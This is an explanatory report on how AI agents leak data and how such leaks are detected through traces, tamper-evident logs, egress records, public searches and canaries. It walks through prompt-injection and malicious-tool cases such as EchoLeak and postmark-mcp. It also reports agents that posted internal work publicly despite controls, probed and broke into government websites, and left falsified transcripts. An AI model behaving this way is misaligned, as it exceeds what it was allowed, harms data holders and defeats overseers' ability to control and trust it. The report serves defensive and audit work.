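# Detecting and reporting data leaks by AI agents after they have happened

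## How an AI agent leaks data and who holds the evidence

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to the user, an agent can also open files, query a database, send email or publish code. Companies allow this because the work requires it, but the same access makes data leaks possible. Exfiltration, the movement of data to a person or place with no authority to have it, can result from an attack, the agent's own overreach or an accident. Often nobody notices at the time, and someone has to establish weeks or months later what data left, where it went and whom to tell.

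### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent works in a loop. Software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools. The model then writes a request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as the address, subject line and body of an email. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result, as text, to the model's input for the next request. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. TechInformed, reporting on guidance from the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes systems that add memory and planning to this loop and can create sub-agents for parts of a job, so one instruction from a person may trigger many calls. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists "accountability gaps" among the risks in its notice of the same guidance.

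A trace records the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results of one run in time order, and it can be very long. When the evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 traces, which did not cover a small part of the activity.

Suppose a company asks an agent to go through its support mailbox and send the manager a weekly summary. The agent signs in with credentials the company gave it, reads two hundred messages, looks up some of the customers in a database and emails the summary. But during the run it also makes one extra tool call, which emails forty customer records to a stranger. The database log shows an approved account making a permitted query, no password was stolen, and no unfamiliar program ran on the network. The only unusual thing in the run is the recipient's address.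 MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a standard catalogue of attack techniques, describes this pattern, in which sensitive data is placed in the inputs of a tool call and sent out "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". Besides email, the entry lists edited documents, customer-management records and generated images as ways to send the data out.

### Three routes out

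An outsider can steer an agent without logging in to anything, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office mail and documents, worked this way. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how one crafted email could draw data out of the system without any action by the recipient. The more familiar form of the attack requires a click. As the software developer Simon Willison explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the hidden instructions make the model fetch private data and write it into a link's address, and clicking the link sends the data to the attacker's server. Willison argues that the danger arises wherever one system combines private data, text from strangers and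 some way of sending things out. Useful office assistants often combine all three.

The outsider can instead supply the tool the agent uses. In September 2025 the security firm Koi found that postmark-mcp, a free package that let AI assistants send email, had begun copying every message to its developer's server. The package imitated a genuine one from the email service Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and added the backdoor in the next. The backdoor was a single line of code that added a hidden recipient to each email. Emails that agents sent through the package still went out as requested.

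It is unclear how much mail the developer collected. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day but describes the figure as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each at a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, which is about eight days' worth at Koi's weekly rate. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many victims there were, since one organisation may download a package many times. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

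An agent can leak data without any outsider's involvement if it exceeds its authority while pursuing its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, results go on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. The model posted there, despite controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI concludes from this and a second incident that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

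Accidental publication may be the most common of the three, though nobody has a good count. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images in public view on GitHub. They came from over 300 organisations according to Glow, and from 343 according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026). Developers had asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to their work so that colleagues could review it. GitHub accepts such images through a web browser, but the agents were working from a command line, so they put the images in a public repository, where reviewers and anyone else could see them.

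At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features still months from release. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large ones, the agent had found the tool by itself. Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with a toy project, where the agent reasoned in writing that a new public repository was the only way to let reviewers see the pictures, and raised no concern about making them public.

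Besides screenshots, accidental leaks also happen through code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security firm GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million passwords, keys and similar secrets exposed on GitHub in 2025. That total includes human mistakes, but code written with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human-written code.

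Overreach can be hard to distinguish from an accident. Anthropic reports that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model, while preparing some code for a colleague inside the company, posted it on a public GitHub page "against the user's intent". Whether the model was disobedient or careless depends on what the user had said, which has to be checked in the trace, but anyone with a web browser can confirm that the page was public.

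### Accessible, read, gone, used

A data leak can involve four separate facts: someone without authority could have reached the data, an agent or a person read it, it left the system, and someone outside received or used it. Each needs its own evidence, and an earlier one can be true without the later ones. News reports tend to blur these facts by using "leaked", "exposed" and "accessed" interchangeably.

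In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum, and an employee who followed it made sensitive data accessible to engineers who had no right to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says this lasted over two hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says nearly two, and describes the whole incident as alleged. Neither duration shows whether any engineer opened a file. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is also known only to have made data accessible. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so customers' data was accessible for some months. Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.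 That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

An agent running inside the organisation that owns the data can read a payroll file and use one number from it without sending anything outside. The exception is when an outside company hosts the model, because the text then goes to that company, normally under a contract that allows it. When the agent itself runs on somebody else's computers, reading the data also takes it out of the organisation, because the tool call sends its result to those computers. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent as having "accessed" non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal, but that word doesn't specify how much data the agent read or how much left the portal.

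The data in the screenshots had certainly leaked, since Glow's researchers, who were outsiders, saw the images. We can't tell from the images whether anyone with worse motives got them earlier. Similarly, in the postmark-mcp case, a hidden recipient on an email is good evidence that a copy went to the developer's address, but it is not evidence that he read it.

Proof that someone used leaked data is rare, because people who steal data do not usually disclose it. OpenAI has proof for the contest result only because the people who used the result were open about it. The company closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, during a test by the AI firm Prime Intellect.

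### Who holds which record

Different parties hold the evidence for these facts. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, is best placed to keep the trace. The data holder, the organisation whose systems held the data, may have access logs and may have planted canaries, which are fake records, links or credentials that alert their owner when someone uses them. Whoever owns the network may keep egress records, which show the destination, time and volume of outgoing traffic, and sometimes its content. The model and tool suppliers have their own logs. The table lists the most each record can show, if the party kept it.

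| Holder | Typical records | Accessible | Read | Left the system | Received or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Traces; the agent's permissions | Yes, for whatever the agent's credentials open | Yes, if the trace includes the tool's results | Yes, if the data is in a tool call's inputs; no, if the tool makes a hidden copy | Rarely |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, and its output | No | Yes, for text that reached the model | Only that the model requested a transfer | No |
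| Tool provider | Logs of requests, messages and uploads | Sharing settings on material it hosts | Yes, if the tool reads data | Yes | Delivery, and sometimes downloads |
| Data holder | Permission settings; access logs; canaries | Yes | Yes, by account, though not always whether a person or an agent was using it | Sometimes, from unusually large queries or downloads | Only if someone uses a canary |
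| Network owner | Egress records | No | No | Yes: where, when and how much | No |

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that runs its own agent on its own files over its own network fills three of the five. Even then, its records may not reveal a leak. A complete and accurate trace from an agent using postmark-mcp could contain no sign of one, because the tool added the hidden recipient after the model made its request. Koi and Postmark both told users to check their email logs, where the extra address would appear.

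The records also failed to reveal the screenshot leak, but for a different reason. The manufacturer's agent ran on an employee's laptop and published to the employee's personal GitHub account, while the company's security team could see only the company's own GitHub pages. Glow found the same arrangement in 93% of cases. It advises companies to start with the people who work on their private code, including those who have since left, and to check release attachments as well as files, since a repository that looks empty can have releases full of images. Automated scanners are little help because they read text, not images.

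The operator and the data holder are very often different organisations. OpenAI ran the agent that got into the Medicare portal, and the data belonged to the Australian government's side. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents also reached an asset belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing firm. That adds a host and a second data holder. In such cases the operator can have a full account of what its agent did without knowing whose data it touched or how sensitive that data was. The data holder knows exactly what the data was, but may have only a log of ordinary-looking requests from an unfamiliar address. Sometimes the party with the most at stake has no records at all, as with the utility company whose bills appeared on GitHub, which ran neither the agent nor the billing screen.

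Because the evidence is scattered, people disagree about how to detect leaks and how to report them. On detection, some think operators should keep complete logs, since only the trace connects what a person asked for with what the agent did. Others would rely on evidence from outside the operator, because the operator may have no log, may have one that misses the leak, or may prefer not to look. On reporting, some think existing law is enough because most data leaks already fall under breach notification, the legal duty to tell a regulator or the people affected about an exposure of protected data. Others want a separate duty to report AI incidents, which could also cover a case like OpenAI's contest posting, where an agent defeated its controls and published internal work but exposed nobody's personal data.

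## The case for complete logs kept by the operator

An agent can affect the outside world only through its tool calls, and the software that carries them out can record each one as it happens. If the record is stored where the agent can't change it, the operator should be able to find out what leaked by searching for every call that sent something outside the organisation and reading what it contained. Nobody else can do this. In the support mailbox example, where an agent emailed forty customer records to a stranger, the database log shows a permitted query and the mail server shows an outgoing message. Only the operator's log can connect the two with each other and with the manager's request for a weekly summary.

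Shah and Kathrotia, two Google researchers, make the most detailed version of this argument in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). They say that the software around the model has to write the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and that the records should be kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Chen, Wang and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency and the University of Technology Sydney, reviewed 50 papers on agent security in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026). They call for agents whose actions an operator can govern and audit, but found only three audits and two papers on day-to-day operations among the 50, compared with eleven on attacks.

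Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, has a commercial interest in this view but has also tried the approach on its own staff. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains that a coding agent runs under the developer's account, in programs the developer started. Ordinary security software therefore can't tell the agent's commands from the developer's, which is one of the first distinctions an investigator wants to make after an incident.

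### One entry, field by field

The table shows what a complete log entry might contain for the call that emailed the forty records. The values are invented, and the fields are simplified from the format Shah and Kathrotia propose.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and user identity | Run 8f2c, started by the support manager | Whose task was the agent working on? |
| Time | 3 June, 14:03:22 | When did the data leave, and what else happened around then? |
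| Tool | Email, send message | By what route did it leave? |
| Arguments | Recipient's address, subject line, body with forty records | Where did it go, and what was it? |
| Result, or its hash | "Accepted for delivery" | Did the call succeed? |
| Data labels | Confidential; from the customer database | How sensitive was it, and where did it come from? |
| Permission relied on | General permission to send email | What allowed the agent to do this? |
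| Parent step | Step 212, reading a customer's message | What led to the call? |

For a leak, the arguments matter most, because they contain the leaked data and the address it went to. When the tool reads data, the result matters more, because it contains what the agent saw. Results can be large, so the log may keep only a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one. An investigator who still has the original file can therefore use the hash to confirm that the agent read exactly that version. Without the file, the hash is of little use, because nobody can recover the contents from it.

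The labels and the parent step help with leaks that look like ordinary work. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions, opens a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. The agent has permission to take every one of these actions, so a plain log shows only normal-looking calls. If the software labels data when it enters the run and carries the label along, the operator can search for any call that sent confidential data outside. The operator can then use the parent step to trace the leak back to the bug report.

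Keeping labels attached is difficult in long runs. When an agent's input grows too long, the software replaces older material with a summary, which may drop the label or an instruction from the user. If the summary instead takes the lowest trust label of the steps it covers, one untrusted web page causes everything to be marked as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

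The permission field needs a count as well as a name. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may use a single approval several times, so a log that records only the approval would make the repeat uses look authorised. Current logs often contain much less. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing records of agent runs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times.

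Shah and Kathrotia measured how much the extra fields add using 240 multi-step runs, half of them normal and half containing a planted fault, such as hidden instructions from outside or an approval that the agent reused. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults, while their full records revealed 118 and produced no false alarms. The test favours their design because they chose the faults and built the records to cover the places where those faults occur. Some of the faults, such as a summary that omits one of the user's instructions, also need not involve a leak. A tool-call log with full arguments may well be enough to establish what data left, and the other fields matter more for explaining why it left.

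### Joining entries across services

One run may pass through a model provider, a database and an email service, each with its own log. Matching the entries by time alone is unreliable, because clocks differ and many runs happen at once. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, uses identifiers instead. Each run gets a trace ID. Each step in the run, called a span, gets its own ID and is recorded with the ID of the step that caused it. When one service calls another, it sends these IDs with the request, and the second service writes them into its own log. A search for one trace ID then finds the entries from every service that recorded it.

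Shah and Kathrotia compared their own log format with OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems. They found that the conventions cover times, the role of each component and tool-call IDs, but not labels for trust and sensitivity or the number of times an agent has used an approval. In their test, an OpenTelemetry-style log caught 28 of the 120 faults and wrongly flagged 42 of the 120 normal runs. Operators can add the missing fields to ordinary OpenTelemetry records, so they don't necessarily need a new standard.

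Tool calls have a second set of identifiers. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, the standard that the malicious email package postmark-mcp was written for. Each MCP request has an ID that is repeated in the reply, so a log on either side can match a call to its result. The ID is unique only within one session, so the log must also record the session.

This pairing also protects against forged records. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text, posing as information about where data came from, made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this by tying each result to a call that the software had really made. Chen and colleagues think MCP could "in principle" become a common place for audit records, since so many tools already use it. But this still relies on the tool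 supplier to record what its tool does, and the developer of postmark-mcp had no reason to log the extra recipient.

### How a hash chain reveals a later edit

A log is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it undetected. Hashes can reveal changes, but storing a hash beside each entry gives little protection, because anyone who can alter an entry can also recalculate its hash or delete both.

A better method is to hash the whole log each time it grows. Call the hash function H, and let h(i) be the hash of entries 1 to i together. A change to any earlier entry would then change every later hash. This is slow, however, because adding the millionth entry means processing a million entries again. The shortcut is to notice that h(i−1) already depends on everything up to entry i−1, so it can stand in for all of it:

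h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Each new entry now takes one short calculation, however long the log is.

The last hash still covers the whole log. Suppose two logs of the same length end in the same hash, h(n). With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same output. So both logs must have the same entry n and the same h(n−1). The same reasoning applies to h(n−1), and so on back to the first entry, so the two logs are identical.

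Take three entries from the mailbox run. In entry 1 the agent looks up forty customer records, in entry 2 it emails them to a stranger, and in entry 3 it emails the summary to the manager. The log stores:

- h(1) = H(h(0), entry 1)
- h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2)
- h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3)

Later, somebody changes the recipient in entry 2 to the manager's address. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets the right value for h(1), but the altered entry 2 no longer produces the stored h(2). If that person also replaced h(2) with a new value, entry 3 would fail the check, because the software calculated h(3) from the old h(2).

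If the editor also recalculates h(3), the whole chain is consistent again, and only someone with a copy of the original h(3) can detect the change. They could also detect the removal of entry 3 from the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The operator therefore has to sign the newest hash with a key that the editor doesn't have, or store it externally. Shah and Kathrotia describe one system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that groups entries and can publish a hash for each group on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions and changes of order.

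A hash chain does not prove that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the software recorded the wrong recipient, missed a call or accepted a falsified transcript, the chain preserves the error. Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their claims cases where the operator can rewrite the store or an attacker has already taken over the software around the model. They also list as unsolved the problems of agents acting through a channel the log doesn't cover and attackers flooding the log with events.

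### Elastic's 13 million tool calls

Elastic's deployment is a good test of how well the idea works in an ordinary company. In the two months after a rollout in May, it covered nearly 900 users on over 1,100 machines and logged more than 13 million tool-call events. Staff used Cursor, a coding tool that can run an outside program at fixed points in an agent's loop, such as before a command runs or after the agent edits a file. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs at those points. Each time, it adds one line to a file on the employee's computer, and other software sends that line to a central database.

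Each log entry records the time, user, machine, model, session, tool, command and file path. Elastic can therefore use a single query to find which machines ran an agent that read a private key last week. It also found unexpected patterns in normal use. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands, and they were connected to more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. The company's earlier list of servers had included only those that people remembered to mention.

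A log of commands from the employees' laptops would probably have helped with the screenshot leak that Glow found, because it would have included the uploads, whichever GitHub accounts they went to.

Elastic acknowledges, however, that several of its design choices leave gaps. The script approves every action before recording it, so that a logging fault can't hold up a developer's work. If the script crashes, the action goes ahead unrecorded. On Apple computers, employees can edit the log file before its contents reach the central database, and a developer with administrator rights can remove the script. For the Linux machines, Elastic distributes the script through its company Cursor account, so the script doesn't record agents that employees run under a personal login.

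Elastic describes the system as "tamper-evident at the fleet level", meaning that an active machine whose events suddenly stop would stand out. This is weaker protection than a hash chain provides, because a changed line on a busy machine would not stand out. A lack of events also does not always indicate tampering. During the rollout, Elastic's management system showed the script in place everywhere while no data arrived, because Cursor reads the relevant settings only when it starts and people had not restarted it.

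The deployment shows that a company can log agents on this scale without much resistance from staff. It is weaker evidence that a company can find leaks with the logs, since Elastic describes searches and dashboards but does not describe using them to reconstruct a leak.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

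Two further articles of the Act cover keeping the logs. Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26 (European Commission's *Article 26*) applies to deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system, and so to most operators in the sense used here. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially data-protection law, requires otherwise.

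None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

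The Act also doesn't specify which data a compliant log must contain, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, for which the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Two draft standards should add some detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, mentions errors, times, component IDs and, where privacy allows, user IDs, but no fixed format. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

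The law therefore doesn't require complete logs for detecing data leaks by agents. Article 12 doesn't mention tool-call arguments or protection against later edits. An agent that summarises email or writes code is not normally a high-risk system, so these articles probably wouldn't cover most of the leaks described so far, even after 2028.

### Cost, retention and personal data

Storage cost is the easiest objection to answer. Shah and Kathrotia take 512 bytes as a typical size for a log record, so a run with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte, which is a lot for a small firm but affordable for a company running agents on that scale. At that record size, Elastic's 13 million events would fit in under seven gigabytes, though its real entries are presumably larger because they also include the original data from Cursor.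 Speed is not much of a problem either, since writing a record typically took less than a ten-thousandth of a second in Shah and Kathrotia's tests.

These figures cover only identifiers, hashes and labels. The full text of what an agent read and sent takes more space, and images take far more. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes. Text that an agent read from a stable file may still be available later, but a screenshot of a changing web page can't be retaken, so an operator who wants to know what the agent saw there has to store the screenshots.

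Short retention is a more serious objection, because a log is no help if the operator deletes it before anyone suspects a leak. Few operators publish how long they keep agent logs. Elastic's script deletes the files on employees' computers after 30 days, but by then the central database, which Elastic treats as the lasting record, should have a copy. The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months.

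Six months can be too short when an agent has a memory that lasts between runs. Hidden instructions on a web page might enter that memory in January and lead the agent to email data out in September. With a six-month log, the operator would have the September email but not the January page. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the history behind a memory for as long as the memory exists. A written retention policy is not enough on its own. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have one but often can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

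Longer retention makes the privacy problem worse. The complete entry for the mailbox leak contains forty customer records, so the log is another copy of the leaked data and could itself leak. It also records in detail how employees work. To address this, Elastic left file contents, prompts and model responses out of its log, limited access to a small team, and told staff before the rollout what it would collect. Staff did not object to the principle. Without file contents, however, Elastic's log can show that an agent opened a customer file and then ran an upload command, but not which customers were in the file that day.

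Shah and Kathrotia would keep more and protect it better. Their design puts the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store, and the log refers to it. For fixed identifiers, they suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for identifiers such as phone numbers, because a thief could hash every possible number and look for matches. Keyed hashes work less well for content, because an investigator can use them to check whether a known item appears in the log but not to discover an unknown one. Shah and Kathrotia also accept that hashes can't replace images. Their design seems a reasonable compromise for a company with a capable security team, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because someone must still hold the full text if investigators are to find out what leaked.

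### Logs with missing entries

The hardest objection is that a log can have gaps its owner doesn't know about. In *Copilot broke your audit log*, on the security company Pistachio's website, the researcher Zack Korman describes one he found on 4 July 2025 in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned information from it without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. Korman reported the problem to Microsoft. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August.

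Microsoft did not tell its customers, and it informed Korman of that decision on 14 August, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that organisations therefore didn't know their logs were incomplete. The problem may also have been old, since heise online reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, spoke publicly in August 2024, a year before the fix, about errors in Copilot's logging of file access.

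Accounts differ on what was missing. The AI Incident Database describes file access with no log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that recorded the use of Copilot but not the name of the file. Even in the second account, an investigator who searched the log for a leaked file would have found no sign that Copilot had opened it, and could have wrongly concluded that nobody had read it through Copilot. The fix doesn't help with earlier incidents, because it can't supply details the software never recorded.

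Supporters of complete logs can reply that this is a reason to test logs, and such tests work. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test by the monitoring company Datadog of Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog made a series of changes to an agent, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. Four kinds of event were missing, covering changes to an agent's sharing, sign-in, logging and publication settings. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but when Datadog tested again in November, two were no longer appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the fault.

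This kind of test covers only the actions the tester thinks to try, and the second failure shows that a good result can go out of date within weeks. Operators who run their own agent software can repeat the test after every update and fix what they find. Customers of a hosted assistant generally can't put their own recording software between the model and its tools, so they depend on the vendor to keep the log and to tell them when it is wrong. In both Microsoft cases, someone outside the company reported the gap.

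## The case for evidence from outside the operator

A complete log helps with a leak only if its entries are correct, the operator searches them, and the operator tells others what it finds. People who prefer evidence from outside the operator doubt that anyone can count on all three.

An operator has little reason to read millions of ordinary-looking tool calls before someone complains. For at least six months of 2026, AI agents, at least some of them OpenAI's, probed other organisations' websites for obscure statistics. *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the non-profit lab Transluce needed only weeks to find evidence of this in open records. OpenAI had much better records, but it is unclear when the company first noticed.

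An operator that knows about an incident may still be slow to disclose it. In late July 2026, the security company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed this separately, with Google last.

The records may also be wrong, as when Microsoft's Copilot left file access out of customers' logs. After the break-in at Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small.

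### Server logs and egress records

The data holder's server log covers every request that reached its machines, regardless of which records the operator kept. Hugging Face used its own records to reconstruct roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A data holder also knows which of its files were confidential, so it can judge the harm better than an operator that sees only file names.

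Server logs are much weaker evidence of who sent the requests. They show an address or an account, and either may belong to an intermediary. In June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found these requests in the archive's records and reported them in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. The department's log would presumably show the archive's address and nothing about the operator.

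Egress records come from the edge of the network, so they include traffic that the agent's software failed to log. Most traffic is encrypted, so the records usually show only its destination, time and volume. That can be enough to detect a large leak. If one laptop sent a thousand screenshots to GitHub, someone might notice the volume and ask why. The forty customer records in the support mailbox example would be harder to notice, because they are only a few kilobytes of text, less than a typical web page, and would go to the same mail service that the company uses all day.

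The operator often owns the network, in which case egress records aren't really outside evidence. They are still worth keeping, because a different system writes them. If the egress record shows an upload at 14:03 and the agent's log has no entry for then, the log has a gap. An outsider can make the same comparison only if a cloud host or internet provider has kept its own copy of the egress records.

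### Searching public places

Some leaked data ends up in public, where anyone can find it without access to the operator's systems. Glow found the 13,000 leaked screenshots this way. The cloud-security company Wiz searched GitHub for passwords and keys belonging to leading AI companies and found that 65% of the companies had leaked some, according to eSecurity Planet's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. Besides current files, Wiz searched old versions, deleted copies, the logs of automated jobs, and the personal projects of people who worked at the companies.

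Wiz then tried to tell every affected company. Kobie reports in *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* that in half of the cases, Wiz got no reply or its message didn't get through. So an operator can still be unaware of a leak after it has become public and an outsider has found it.

This kind of search works best for keys, which have a format that a program can recognise, unlike a customer's billing record. Finding a key on GitHub also doesn't show whether a person or an agent put it there. Data that an agent emailed to one stranger may never appear in public.

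### Agents in other people's records

Public records can also show what agents were trying to do, even if no leaked data turns up. The most productive source so far has been urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for its users and reports what it finds. Agents with restricted internet access used it to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. Many of the reports were public and included the full address, so they preserved the agents' requests.

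On 23 September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues published about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The first clear case, on 6 March, was an attempt to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, the agent tried a service that extracts the text of web pages, then wrote a small program into a web address. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025, and similar activity continued until at least 16 September.

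In May and June, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site. Apparently, nobody had given these agents a hacking task. They made only a few attempts on each site, and Transluce found no sign that any succeeded.

urlquery.net reports do not identify the operator, so the researchers had to infer who it was. They tied the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They had no such direct link for the New Mexico attempt.

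In the Department of Education case, more than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those were for data that would answer one question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google test of web research. This is good evidence that the agents were working on a test question, but weaker evidence that they were OpenAI's, since anyone can type "oai" into a web address and any developer can use a public test. Transluce was more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attacks, and did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

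Other researchers soon reported more cases. One linked 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents (Riley, 2026, *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*). Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, found that OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of that data was public, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

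These researchers established a pattern of behaviour but learned very little about leaks. Transluce followed up on the government sites and found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information. Its records were also incomplete, because urlquery.net allows private scans and agents may have used routes that left no public record.

An Australian case shows that outside records can miss successful attacks. On the day of Transluce's first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had tried to hack four government websites and had succeeded at one, where they wrote files to an internal server of the national health system. Transluce's records contained only failed attempts on a different health site. Сизов reports that OpenAI later announced it had contacted dozens of victims. OpenAI could presumably identify them from records that no outsider had.

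### The Dragos canary study

A canary can reveal a theft whatever route the thief took, because the signal comes from the stolen data itself. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing canaries, secrets that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

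Dragos tested companies that run models for other people, not agents. But an agent sends the text it reads to its model, so someone stealing data from inside the company running the model would get that text too. The operator's trace would look normal because nothing unusual happened on the agent's side.

Each secret appeared in only one prompt. It might be a web link or a working key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which logged every attempt to use the key. When someone tried a key, Dragos could look up the prompt that contained it and the model, route and privacy setting used, as KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains.

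Prompts often pass through several companies on their way to a model. To trace these routes, Dragos sent prompts containing image links that recorded the address of any system that fetched them. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because the error messages revealed which companies had passed the requests on. Of the roughly two thousand routes it traced, several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

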